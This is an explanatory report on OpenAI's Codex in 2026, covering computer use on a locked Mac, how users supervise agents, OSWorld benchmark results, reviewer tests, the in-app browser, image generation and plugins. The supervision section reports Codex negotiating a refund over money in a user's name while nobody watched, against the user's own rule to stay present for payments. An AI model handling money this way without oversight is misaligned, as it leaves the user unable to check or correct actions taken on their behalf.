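Later in May, OpenAI added locked use, an optional setting that lets Codex operate apps on a locked Mac. The usual permissions for computer use, Screen Recording and Accessibility, don't let Codex past the lock screen. As heise's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* explained, Apple requires an authorization plug-in for that, a component that takes part in the Mac's decision to unlock. Codex installs one when the user turns on the setting. OpenAI's manual page describes what happens next:

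1. The user leaves the Mac locked and starts a task from a connected device, such as a phone.
2. When the task needs an app, Codex checks that the request to unlock comes from an active, trusted computer-use turn. If it doesn't, Codex refuses and asks the user to unlock the Mac by hand.
3. If the request passes, Codex temporarily unlocks the Mac. It covers every display, so people nearby can't see the desktop, and blocks local use.
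4. If someone touches the keyboard, mouse or trackpad, Codex locks the Mac again. It can't unlock it automatically until the user has done so by hand.

OpenAI released a picture of the cover along with the feature. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* describes the cover as an overlay with the words "Codex is Using Your Mac" and a prompt to press any key or click to unlock.

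OpenAI calls the authorization window "short-lived" but doesn't say how long it lasts. The window applies only to the attempt to unlock. Codex presumably keeps the desktop unlocked behind the cover for as long as it needs the app, which could be much longer. OpenAI adds that other apps and local processes can't use the plug-in to unlock the Mac. These safeguards help prevent a passer-by from using the unlocked computer, but they don't make Codex less likely to click the wrong button, and they make such a mistake harder for anyone in the room to see.

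### What the user can still supervise

An agent that takes over the screen is easy to watch, since the user can do little else. When agents work in the background, the user can do other things but supervises them much less closely. Someone writing an email while three agents work is more likely to notice a notification that a task has finished or needs approval than an individual click. Supervision then depends on when Codex asks for permission and how carefully the user checks the result.

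With locked use, the user can see the work only through their phone. They can still answer questions and redirect the agent, but have to judge its actions from messages and screenshots. That makes it hard to follow OpenAI's safety advice to stay present when a task involves payments, credentials, or account or security settings. OpenAI gives this advice on its manual page but doesn't explain there whether watching from a phone is enough.

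The jxnl.co post describes a similar rule. Its author lets Codex research and draft, but stays present for payments, credentials, account changes and security settings. The post also shows how quickly this rule becomes hard to apply. After a package was stolen, the author told Codex to keep checking Amazon's support chat until a person joined, then do its best to get a refund. Codex secured the refund while the author was in the shower. The result was good, but Codex had negotiated over money in the author's name with nobody watching.

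## How well computer use performs

Researchers usually measure computer use by giving an agent a set of tasks in a virtual machine and checking how many it completes. On the best-known test, the model in Codex at launch scored slightly above the human baseline, and newer models score well above it. But those tests ran on Linux machines that nobody else was using. Much of the evidence for Codex on a Mac comes from reviewers who each tried a handful of tasks.

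### How OSWorld tests an agent

OSWorld, which the research group XLANG Lab released in April 2024, has 369 tasks, of which 101 involve more than one application. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), each task consists of an instruction in ordinary language, a saved state of a virtual machine with certain files and windows open, and a script that checks the machine at the end. One task asks the agent to copy an image from the desktop to the cursor's position in a document. Before the agent starts, the setup opens the document in LibreOffice Writer, a free word processor, and moves the cursor to the ninth line. The agent can then complete the task in any way, because the script checks only the result.

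Judging the result was difficult. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about 300 problems reported by users of the benchmark. Some websites had changed or blocked the agent as a bot, some instructions were ambiguous, and some scoring scripts rejected correct answers. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document without specifying whether the empty line between them counted. About ten people spent roughly two months fixing the benchmark, and the lab released the new version as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

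People completed 72.36% of the original tasks and the best model in 2024 completed 12.24%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). XLANG Lab kept the human figure of about 72% for the repaired version, but people might score higher on it because the grading scripts now reject less correct work. A model that scores 75% on the repaired version therefore doesn't necessarily outperform people.

### Scores at launch and since

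GPT-5.4, which OpenAI recommended for Codex at launch, scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 47.3% for the earlier GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model as reported by the technology site DevStyler. GPT-5.4 beat the human baseline by about ten of the benchmark's 369 tasks. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI added to Codex later in April, reached 78.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0%, according to a table of the companies' own figures in R&D World (2026). In an official run on August 1, Fable 5 scored 86.0%, according to results reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

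Scores this high leave little room to separate the best models. In June 2026, XLANG Lab released a harder test, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a guide, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and recovering the employee's details from an earlier claim. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. If the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask the user, played by another language model, before submitting.

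OSWorld 2.0 scores agents in two ways. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent passes, while full completion requires passing them all. An agent that does everything right except attach one receipt could get most of the partial credit and still fail the task. The research group Epoch AI charts the benchmark using full completion, because full completion is closer to what a user wants from an agent working unattended.

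| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial score | OSWorld 2.0, full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 65.7% (offline tasks) | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 70.2% (offline tasks) | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% (offline tasks) | – |

Completion rates are low largely because the tasks are long. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time and never recovered from a mistake would finish 74% of tasks that take 30 steps, about the average length in the original OSWorld, but only 5% of tasks that take 300. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, but the models that XLANG Lab studied spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than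 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The agents lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Clicking was rarely the problem.

The last three rows of the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026. These scores cover only tasks that work without internet access, so they aren't directly comparable with the June scores. GPT-6 Astra also scored well in an outside test. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 50 tasks from OSWorld and 52 from OSWorld 2.0, chosen to represent the full sets. With partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored up to 91.6% on the shorter OSWorld tasks and 76.9% on the longer OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

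Full completion has probably improved too, though it's hard to tell by how much. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, about twice the best result from June. But that figure probably comes from Anthropic's own report on the model, which OpenAI says used modified tasks and grading.

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI compared them on Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields and runs on Windows and Linux, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI had reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests about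 64.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 59% for Fable 5.2. The comparison is slightly uneven because Fable's result leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model. The exam is also only partly a test of computer use, since just 34% of tasks in the public version name graphical software as the main tool, and a model can do much of the work with commands and code.

### Why the scores don't measure Codex on a Mac

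OSWorld's tasks run in Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with programs such as LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. A Mac user is more likely to want help with Keynote or Apple Music, whose menus and dialogs work differently. Much of the skill probably carries over, but an Ubuntu score doesn't measure how much is lost on a Mac.

The tools also differ. In OSWorld 2.0 and cua-speedrun, the models worked from screenshots, while Codex on a Mac also gets text from the accessibility tree. A change of tools can matter as much as a change of model. Codex gained 10 points in well-labeled Mac apps when Liu and colleagues gave it their own tools, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified.

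OSWorld's virtual machines also have no user who might sort a list while the agent is reading it, copy something to the shared clipboard or close the wrong window. OSWorld 2.0 includes some disturbances, with new information arriving during 10 of its 108 tasks and the screen changing continually in 6. *Desktop-Delta Bench* also mentions AgentHijack, a test that adds pop-ups, resolution changes and competing apps to OSWorld tasks. These conditions are closer to ordinary use of a Mac, but dismissing a pop-up is easier than noticing that the user has changed the data the agent is working with.

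Company scores can also slightly overstate a product's performance. OpenAI reports the best result from any reasoning setting, and warns that its research setup may give slightly different output from ChatGPT. A Codex user who chooses a faster setting may get worse results than those in the table.

### What reviewers found

Two reviews describe specific computer-use tasks on a Mac. The MacStories reviewer used Codex with GPT-5.4 for a day just after the April release. In July, TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* tested the merged desktop app through ChatGPT Work, the app's mode for general tasks.

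| Test | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MacStories | Find and play an album | Codex played it |
| MacStories | Summarize updates from Slack, Ivory and Unread | Codex combined all three in one report |
| MacStories | Create, install and check shortcuts | Codex installed dozens and was still working after six hours |
| TechFinitive | Find and play a playlist in Spotify | ChatGPT played it |
| TechFinitive | Create an A3 page in InDesign | ChatGPT finished in two and a half minutes |
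| TechFinitive | Design a magazine cover in InDesign | ChatGPT made an editable cover in ten minutes |
| TechFinitive | Make a Keynote presentation from a spreadsheet and a report | ChatGPT made it, apparently outside Keynote |

The MacStories reviewer made the album request deliberately vague, asking for the latest record by a masked band from Quebec whose name he had forgotten. Codex identified the band by searching the web before using the Music app. The other two tasks are harder to score. The reviewer doesn't mention checking the three-app report for missed posts, and he published before the shortcuts job was finished, so there is no final count of how many shortcuts worked.

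TechFinitive gave ChatGPT a folder with a fictional fashion company's sales spreadsheet and annual report. ChatGPT produced a presentation, but seemed to build it in the background and use Keynote only to convert the file. XLANG Lab saw similar behavior from GPT-5.5 in OSWorld 2.0, where the model did 78% of its work through code, APIs or files. Code may well be the better method, but the TechFinitive test shows little about whether the agent can operate Keynote.

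*Codex report* (Hall, 2026), published by 9to5Mac at the end of August, covers a longer period, the four months Hall spent building things with Codex and ChatGPT on his Mac. Hall describes himself as a writer, not a programmer, and says Codex didn't appeal to him at first. That began to change when OpenAI added computer use in April. His experience suggests that computer use can attract people who had no interest in a coding agent, but the article doesn't give a success rate for the feature.

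The album test shows that Codex can find a button in Apple Music and press it, but one reviewer's test can't establish how often it would succeed. An agent that fails half the time would still complete three tasks in a row in one out of eight attempts. Reviewers also choose their own tasks. The MacStories reviewer has years of experience with Mac automation, which makes him a good judge of rival tools but perhaps also better than most people at giving them suitable tasks.

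Measuring a reliable success rate requires running the same tasks many times from the same starting point. Aggarwal and colleagues did this with GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, running their 50 OSWorld tasks five times. The model averaged 90.8%, with a variation of 1.8 points. A similar experiment with OpenAI's plugin on a Mac would answer most of the questions the reviews leave open.

### Speed

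In April, Codex was slower than a skilled person who knew the app well, according to MacStories. The reviewer called GPT-5.4 "kind of slow" and got much faster results from Codex's fast mode or, for simple tasks, from GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark.

In TechFinitive's InDesign tests, ChatGPT took two and a half minutes to create a blank page, which takes a person a few clicks, because it had to repeatedly look at the window and choose an action. The other task, a magazine cover, also required it to generate a picture and lay out the text. The reviewer thought a human designer would struggle to do all of that in ten minutes. The agent seems to save the user the most time when the task involves making something, and the least when the whole job is a few clicks. Its slowness matters less when it runs in the background, if the user can do something else in the meantime.

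Newer models are faster. Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra at its low setting averaged about 90 seconds per short OSWorld task, slightly less than the two-minute median for people. On the longer OSWorld 2.0 tasks, it took about 15 minutes at its high setting. OpenAI reports a longer time for those tasks, roughly 40 minutes in a simulation, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The setups and task sets differ, but both times are well below the human median of 1.6 hours. Neither includes the time a person needs to find and fix the agent's mistakes.

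OpenAI updated the Codex harness when it released GPT-6 Astra. It says the two together complete tasks 1.9 times as fast as before on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The current product is therefore probably faster than the versions reviewed in April and July.

Faster software around the model helps only up to a point. Computer-use systems typically take two or three seconds to carry out an action and return a new screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues cut this to a few hundredths of a second at most and found that doing so could make agents slower overall. In one case, GPT-6 Astra opened a Save As dialog but got a screenshot taken before the dialog appeared. The model then simply waited, and the next screenshot, 5.8 seconds later, showed the dialog.

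Less reasoning can backfire in a similar way. When the same researchers moved Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium reasoning, its average time on short tasks fell from 492 to 268 seconds and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At the low setting, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations. GPT-6 Astra, however, took 29% less time on these tasks at medium reasoning than at xhigh, and the two settings scored within two points of each other.

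### Cost and complaints

Computer use can be expensive because the model processes a new picture or description of the screen after nearly every action. In XLANG Lab's June tests, GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 per OSWorld 2.0 task and Claude Opus 4.8 about $72.40. Dividing by the completion rates gives roughly $196 and $351 per fully completed task. Costs have since fallen a lot. Aggarwal and colleagues measured $7.39 per task for GPT-6 Astra at its high setting on their selection of the same tasks. Short tasks were much cheaper, at about $0.71 each, although Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the same top score for $0.11.

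These are API prices. People who use Codex through a ChatGPT plan draw on a usage allowance and can buy credits if they need more. Dollars per benchmark task don't convert simply into a share of that allowance. A long task with many screenshots will presumably use more of it than the same job done through a plugin or a few commands, which is another reason to save computer use for tasks that need it.

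OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models use fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, so users can do more within their limits. GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI cut its API prices by only 20%, so most of the saving must come from using fewer tokens or paying the lower rate for repeated input.

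MacStories, TechFinitive and the jxnl.co post all complain that computer use is slow. TechFinitive's reviewer also complained about interruptions. Even after he had allowed ChatGPT to use any app, it asked before opening apps and before creating or editing files, and macOS separately asked whether ChatGPT could control Keynote. He found this irritating and thought it removed much of the convenience of automation. He would still keep the prompts, and would allow access to any app only for the length of a particular job.

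## The in-app browser and image generation

The Codex desktop app contains a browser, so Codex can work on web pages without clicking through a separate Mac app. In April, OpenAI let users mark a fault on a page in that browser and ask Codex to fix it. The same update added image generation, so Codex can also make the pictures for a site or game while it writes the code.

### From a comment to a changed page

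Suppose the developer of Fieldnotes, the invented note-taking app, is building a pricing page, and the label on one button runs past the button's edge on a narrow screen. OpenAI's *In-app browser*, the manual page for the feature, describes roughly this cycle:

1. The developer or Codex starts a development server, a program that makes the unfinished site available to browsers on the same computer.
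2. The developer opens the page's local address in the in-app browser, next to the thread.
3. The developer turns on Annotation mode, clicks the button and types a comment: keep the label on one line if it fits, otherwise wrap it. Holding Shift while clicking selects an area instead of one element.
4. The developer sends a message in the thread asking Codex to address the comments.
5. Codex finds the code behind the button and edits it.
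6. The page reloads, and the developer checks the result alongside the diff.

Many development servers reload the page by themselves when a file changes. A page opened directly from a file may need a manual reload.

Clicking the button shows Codex which one the developer means, but Codex still has to find the right code. If the page has three price cards, the same few lines probably produce all three buttons, so a fix for one changes the others too. That is usually what the developer wants, though not always. OpenAI suggests setting limits in the message, such as asking Codex to leave the structure of the cards unchanged.

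In May, OpenAI added style controls to the comments. The developer can adjust the font, text, spacing or color of a selected part, see the effect on the page, and send the changes with the comment as a target for Codex to write into the project. According to OpenAI's changelog, version 26.429 of the app fixed comment markers that drifted away from their elements when the user scrolled, zoomed or changed the width of the page.

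### What reaches the agent with a comment

In the manual, a comment contains the user's text, is attached to a selected element or area, and can include style changes. OpenAI doesn't say whether Codex also receives the element's HTML, the page's address, the window's width or a cropped screenshot. Codex must receive something that identifies the selection, because otherwise it couldn't tell which button a comment beginning "This button" refers to.

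It is safest to assume that the comment doesn't tell Codex how the page got into its current state. OpenAI advises users to name the page or local address and the state they care about, such as loading, empty, error or success. If a developer comments on a message that appears only after a failed payment, Codex may open the same address and find no message there. Explaining how to make the payment fail would solve this.

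### From local pages to signed-in sites

At launch, users could open pages on their own computer and public pages that didn't require signing in. The browser had no access to the cookies, extensions or tabs in their regular browser. Public pages were less useful than local ones because users could comment on someone else's site, but Codex couldn't change its code. In the April announcement, OpenAI said it planned to expand the feature so that Codex could "fully command the browser beyond web applications on localhost", meaning the user's own computer.

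OpenAI took the first step later in April, when it released Browser use along with GPT-5.5. Browser use lets Codex click, type and take screenshots in the in-app browser. A developer can ask it to open a settings page, reproduce a layout bug, fix only the controls that overflow and check the page again. OpenAI initially offered Browser use for local servers and pages opened from files, so a person no longer had to do the clicking, but the browser was still mostly limited to local work.

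Codex can also learn things about a page that a screenshot doesn't show. In June, OpenAI added Developer mode, which gives Codex access to network traffic, error messages and performance data through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface that Chrome's own debugging tools use. If a page comes up blank, for example, the error log may show which file is missing. OpenAI says the same release made Browser use up to twice as fast, mainly by reducing the number of exchanges with the browser.

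Codex gained access to signed-in sites through the Chrome extension, which OpenAI released on May 7 for macOS and Windows, according to *The Codex Chrome Extension* (Vaughan, 2026). The extension works in the user's own Chrome profile, so Codex can open Gmail, Salesforce or an internal dashboard with the user's existing login. Codex works in background tabs, so the user can keep browsing in others. That was particularly useful on Windows, where computer use took over the desktop when it arrived three weeks later.

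The drawback is that Codex acts in the user's real accounts. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, Chrome may ask the user to let the extension read and change data on all websites, although Codex also has its own website approvals.

On July 9, OpenAI added a fuller browser to the new ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists sign-in, autofill, password management, extensions and downloads among the browser's features, and the agent can work across several tabs. The browser keeps its own cookies and logins, separate from Chrome's, so users signed in to a site in Chrome may have to sign in again. Annotation mode works much as it did in April.

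| | In-app browser (April) | Chrome extension (May) | Built-in browser (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where pages open | Codex app | The user's Chrome | ChatGPT desktop app |
| Signed-in sites | No | Yes, with existing logins | Yes, after signing in there |
| Browser extensions | No | The user's own | Supported |
| Control by Codex | From late April, mainly for local pages | Yes | Yes, including public sites |
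| Main use | Building and checking web pages | Work in existing accounts | Local pages, research and web tasks inside the app |

Browser use is the agent's ability to operate the browser inside the desktop app. The plugin that provides it is now called Browser.

The July browser also replaced Atlas, the standalone browser that OpenAI had launched in October 2025 and was now starting to retire. OpenAI said the new features built on what it had learned from Atlas. PPC Land (2026) reported that Atlas accounted for 20.3% of the AI agent web traffic that the security company HUMAN measured in May 2026, compared with about 47% for Perplexity's Comet.

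OpenAI has since added site tools, which let a website offer the agent actions to call directly. For example, an online whiteboard could provide a tool for adding a note, so the agent wouldn't have to find the right button. Site tools rely on a proposed standard called WebMCP, and OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says they work only in the built-in browser, not in Chrome. It is too early to say much about how useful they are, since each website has to decide whether to provide any.

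On December 2, OpenAI extended browser and desktop control to Codex's cloud threads, which can now open an app, test its interface and fix bugs while the user's computer is off. These details come from an automatically written DoNews article, *OpenAI升级Codex Cloud，新增浏览器与桌面操作能力* (2026) ("OpenAI upgrades Codex Cloud, adding browser and desktop control"), but Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* reports the same change.

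### How a generated image becomes a project file

Codex could make images before April, but users needed an API key and paid for each image. An older version of OpenAI's *imagegen* skill had Codex run a script that sent the request to gpt-image-1.5 through OpenAI's API. Neowin's *OpenAI expands Codex beyond coding with computer use, memory, and plugins* overlooks this skill when it says developers had to use the ChatGPT app for images. The April update made image generation native to Codex.

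In an early version of the skill for the built-in tool, reproduced in OpenAI's *Codex imagegen*, the user asks for a picture in ordinary words or types `$imagegen`. Codex first decides whether to create a new image or change an existing one. It then turns the request into a more exact description, with the subject, style, composition, any text that must appear and anything to avoid. If the request is already detailed, Codex should organize it without adding ideas of its own.

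Codex sends this description to the image model with the `image_gen` tool. The picture goes into the `generated_images` folder in Codex's directory, outside the project. Codex inspects it and, if something is wrong, tries again with one specific change. Once it has a suitable picture, it copies the file into the project, updates the code that uses it and tells the user where the file is.

Under the skill's rules, Codex must copy a project's images out of Codex's own folder, because a page that refers to a picture there works on the developer's computer but breaks on everyone else's. Codex also must not overwrite an existing picture unless the user asks for a replacement. It saves a new version of `hero.png` as `hero-v2.png`, and the page keeps showing the old picture until Codex changes the reference.

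OpenAI had replaced gpt-image-1.5 with gpt-image-2 in Codex by April 27, eleven days after the announcement, according to Vaughan's *Image Generation in Codex CLI* (2026). Images 2.5 followed in September, and OpenAI released the newest model, Images 2.6, for ChatGPT, Codex and the API on November 4. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), it generates images 50% faster than before, edits them more precisely and can make animated GIFs. API developers can choose between two versions, Flare and Sunburst, but it isn't clear which one Codex's built-in tool uses.

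According to OpenAI's manual for the Codex app, a turn that included image generation with gpt-image-2 used up a ChatGPT plan's allowance three to five times as fast on average as a similar turn without it. For large batches, OpenAI recommends supplying an API key and paying per image. Vaughan gives an April price of about $0.011 for a small, low-quality square image, so 40 of them would have cost about 44 cents.

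### When code or vector graphics are better

The image models produce bitmaps, grids of colored pixels that suit photographs, painted backgrounds and game characters. The skill directs Codex to write code instead for icons, diagrams and simple shapes, and for graphics that have to match a project's existing vector icons or logo. The code is usually HTML and CSS, or SVG, a text format that describes lines and curves.

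An SVG icon stays sharp at any size, and a developer can change its color by editing one line, which a reviewer can then read in a diff. To change a bitmap, Codex has to ask the image model for another version, and the model may alter something else too. Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, asked the Sunburst model to add a raccoon scientist to a line chart. The result showed a raccoon in a lab coat and a chart with readable labels. That is enough for a joke, but someone who relied on the chart would have to check that the line hadn't moved, which wouldn't be necessary if code had drawn the chart from the original numbers.

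Text and controls also belong in code. An image model can draw a convincing "Buy" button in a mockup, but the real page needs a button that works with a keyboard or screen reader. However, the skill's instructions are for Codex to generate an image, not substitute a few SVG shapes, when the user asks for an illustration or a sprite (a small picture of a game character or object).

### A small game, from mockup to correction

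Suppose a developer wants a browser game in which a hedgehog runs left and right to catch falling apples. This example shows where each tool helps and where the work is likely to go wrong.

**Mockup.** The developer asks Codex for a picture of the game in play, with an orchard at dusk, the hedgehog at the bottom and the score in a corner. This is an easy way to settle the style. The mockup is a single flat picture, so cutting out the characters would leave holes in the background. Codex has to generate the background, the hedgehog and the apple separately, using the mockup as a reference. It should write the score in code, because the number changes.

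**Sprites.** The hedgehog needs four pictures: one standing, two running and one catching an apple. If Codex makes them in four separate calls, the snout may be longer in one and the spines darker in another. To reduce this drift, the current version of OpenAI's *imagegen* recommends repeating in every request the features that must stay the same. Newer models should help too. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says that model is better at preserving subjects from reference photos and follows instructions more reliably over several edits, although neither improvement guarantees that animation frames will match.

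Codex could instead ask for all four poses in one picture, called a sprite sheet. The poses are then more likely to look like the same hedgehog, but they may not line up. In a sheet of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, divided into four squares of 512, the feet might be 470 pixels from the top of one square and 490 from the top of the next. If the game draws each square 96 pixels high, the hedgehog shifts by almost 4 pixels between those two frames. Codex can correct this in code by finding the lowest visible pixel in each frame and aligning the frames there.

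The hedgehog also needs a transparent background, or a white box will surround it as it runs through the orchard. The switch to gpt-image-2 made this harder for a while, because that model can't produce transparent backgrounds through the API. A version of the skill on awesomeskills.dev told Codex to request a flat, single-color background and then remove that color with a script. If the background is green, the script may also remove the apple's leaf. The skill now tells Codex to ask the built-in tool for real transparency. Checking each sprite on a dark background before using it is still worthwhile, because a thin white outline doesn't show up on a white page.

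Codex writes the code for a playing field of 960 by 540 pixels, a loop that moves the apples, and a test for whether the hedgehog has caught one. The simplest test checks whether the rectangles of the two pictures overlap. Those rectangles include the transparent margins, so the hedgehog will catch apples that visibly miss it. Using a smaller rectangle around the hedgehog's body fixes that.

Codex then opens the game with Browser use, presses an arrow key and takes a screenshot. The screenshot can show a missing sprite or a score that overlaps a tree, but it probably won't show the hop, which happens between screenshots. Codex also can't play the game properly, because an apple reaches the ground before the model has chosen its next action. To make these checks easier, Codex can add a test mode that freezes the game with an apple just above the hedgehog, then advance the game one frame at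 a time.

**Correction.** The developer now opens the game in a window the size of a phone screen, 390 pixels wide and 844 high, and more than half of the playing field is missing. Codex's first fix might be to shrink everything to fit:

`scale = min(390 / 960, 844 / 540) = 0.41`

The whole field is now visible, but it is only about 219 pixels high, and an apple has shrunk from 48 pixels wide to 20. Most of the screen is empty, and a phone has no arrow keys. The page passes a simple check that nothing overflows, but the game is barely playable. The developer selects the field in Annotation mode and asks for a taller version on upright screens, with larger apples and touch controls underneath. Codex has to write a second layout and check both, because a change to the phone version can easily break the desktop one.

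It is hard to say how often Codex would get such a layout right the first time. OpenAI recommended the April features for web design and games without publishing a success rate, and OSWorld's scripts check whether an agent has completed a task, not whether a page looks good. The sample comments in OpenAI's browser manual describe a button that overflows on mobile and a tooltip that covers the data under it, so OpenAI evidently expects users to find such faults.

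## Plugins and how they connect Codex to other services

A developer's bug reports, build results and team discussions are usually stored on other companies' servers. Codex could reach them by clicking through each website, but a plugin lets it request the information directly. A plugin is a package of components, some of which run on computers that neither the user nor OpenAI controls.

### What a plugin contains

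A plugin can contain skills, app integrations, MCP servers or any combination of them. The apps connect Codex to the user's accounts on services such as GitHub, Slack and Google Drive, according to OpenAI's *Plugins*, the manual page for the feature. Every plugin also needs a manifest, a short file that identifies it. Here is a complete plugin, invented for the team behind Fieldnotes, that contains only a skill. In April 2026, its manifest would have gone in `.codex-plugin/plugin.json`:

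```json
{
  "name": "fieldnotes-tickets",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "description": "How the Fieldnotes team fixes bugs",
  "skills": "./skills/"
}
```

The skill goes in `skills/fix-ticket/SKILL.md`:

```
---
name: fix-ticket
description: Fix a Fieldnotes bug from its Jira ticket.
---

Read the ticket and its comments before changing any code.
Make the smallest change that fixes the bug, then run the tests.
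Don't comment on the ticket until CircleCI has passed your commit.
```

Codex loads a skill when it suits the task, so the description should make clear which tasks the skill suits. The rest is ordinary English that becomes part of the prompt. This skill only changes how Codex uses the abilities it already has. Neowin's *OpenAI launches Codex Plugins to streamline developer workflows* (2026) reports OpenAI's advice to keep a skill on its own while one person is still experimenting with it, and to package it as a plugin once several people or projects need the same setup.

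The August version of OpenAI's *Package your plugin* describes an app as a connection to an MCP server. The file `.app.json` refers to a connection already registered with ChatGPT, while `.mcp.json` contains the settings for a server that comes with the plugin. A plugin can also include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. Codex skips a plugin's hooks until the user has reviewed and trusted them.

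### The Model Context Protocol

MCP, which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a shared format for connecting AI programs to tools. A shared format could reduce the number of integrations needed to connect 5 agents to 40 services from 200, one for each pair, to 45, one for each agent and each service.

When Codex connects to an MCP server, the server returns a list of its tools, with each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The harness offers these tools to the model alongside Codex's own and passes any calls to the server, which runs them and returns the results. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Plugin System*, Codex adds the server's name to each tool's name. The tool `get_run` on a server called `circleci` would become `mcp__circleci__get_run`, so two plugins can use the same tool name without a clash.

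Some MCP servers run on the user's computer, where Codex starts them with a command. Others run on the developer's computers, and Codex reaches them over the internet. A remote server is easier to maintain because the developer can change it without asking users to install anything, but this also means users can't tell from the installed files how the server will behave in the future.

### From the directory to a new thread

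In spring 2026, a user added a plugin like this:

1. The user opened Plugins in the Codex app, chose one and selected "Add to Codex". Codex copied it to a folder on the computer.
2. If the plugin needed an outside account, the user signed in. Some plugins asked for this during installation and others at first use.
3. The user started a new thread. Codex loaded the skills, apps and MCP servers of every enabled plugin as the thread began.
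4. The user described a task, or typed @ and the name of a plugin or skill.

According to Vaughan, threads that were already open didn't pick up a newly installed plugin. OpenAI seems to have relaxed this limit since, because a plugin can now run a setup skill in the same conversation where the user installed it.

At the April press briefing that VentureBeat attended, OpenAI's Andrew Ambrosino said users can mention an app with @ or let Codex work out which apps to use. In the demo, a user asked Codex to check Slack, Gmail, Google Calendar and Notion for anything that needed attention. Naming the services is safer when two plugins do similar jobs. If a developer has both Jira and GitLab connected and asks for "my open issues", Codex could easily return issues from only one of them.

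The directory contained plugins curated by OpenAI, plugins from the user's ChatGPT workspace and plugins the user had created. Teams can also list plugins in a marketplace, which is a catalog file. If a team keeps this file in its code repository, everyone who works on the project sees the same plugins.

### The March and April releases

OpenAI introduced plugins on March 26, 2026, for the desktop app, the command-line tool and the editor extensions. The first plugins included Slack, Figma, Notion, Gmail and Cloudflare. *In ChatGPT Codex merge OpenAI combines apps and plugins*, a post by the MCP company Alpic, puts the initial number at 20. Developers could build their own plugins and share them through marketplaces, but couldn't yet publish them in OpenAI's directory.

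OpenAI announced in April that it was adding "more than 90" plugins, and VentureBeat repeated the figure. Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app* reported 111 new plugins after an OpenAI press briefing, and MacStories wrote that there were over 100. The larger number may be the size of the whole directory, since 20 plugins from March and 91 from April would make 111, but this is a guess, and Engadget describes all 111 as new. "More than 90" is the safer figure because it comes from OpenAI and is true whether the update added 91 plugins or 111.

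OpenAI named nine of the new plugins as especially useful to developers:

| Kind of work | Plugins |
|---|---|
| Tracking bugs and tasks | Atlassian Rovo (for Jira), GitLab Issues |
| Reviewing and testing code | CodeRabbit, CircleCI |
| Running databases and websites | Neon by Databricks, Render |
| Office work | Microsoft Suite |
| Making videos with code | Remotion |
| Planning and testing methods for coding agents | Superpowers |

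The total is the number of packages, which don't each correspond to a single service. Superpowers is mainly a collection of skills, while Microsoft Suite covers several programs. OpenAI's public repository of example plugins, which the GitHub user osolmaz copied as *Plugins*, has a similar mix. One plugin helps build and debug iPhone apps and work on their performance, and another uses Notion for planning, research and meetings.

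The directory soon included plugins for work other than programming. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* describe a later release with 66 plugins for individual apps, including Salesforce and Databricks, and others for specific kinds of work, such as preparing for sales calls or doing financial research.

### Fixing a Jira ticket

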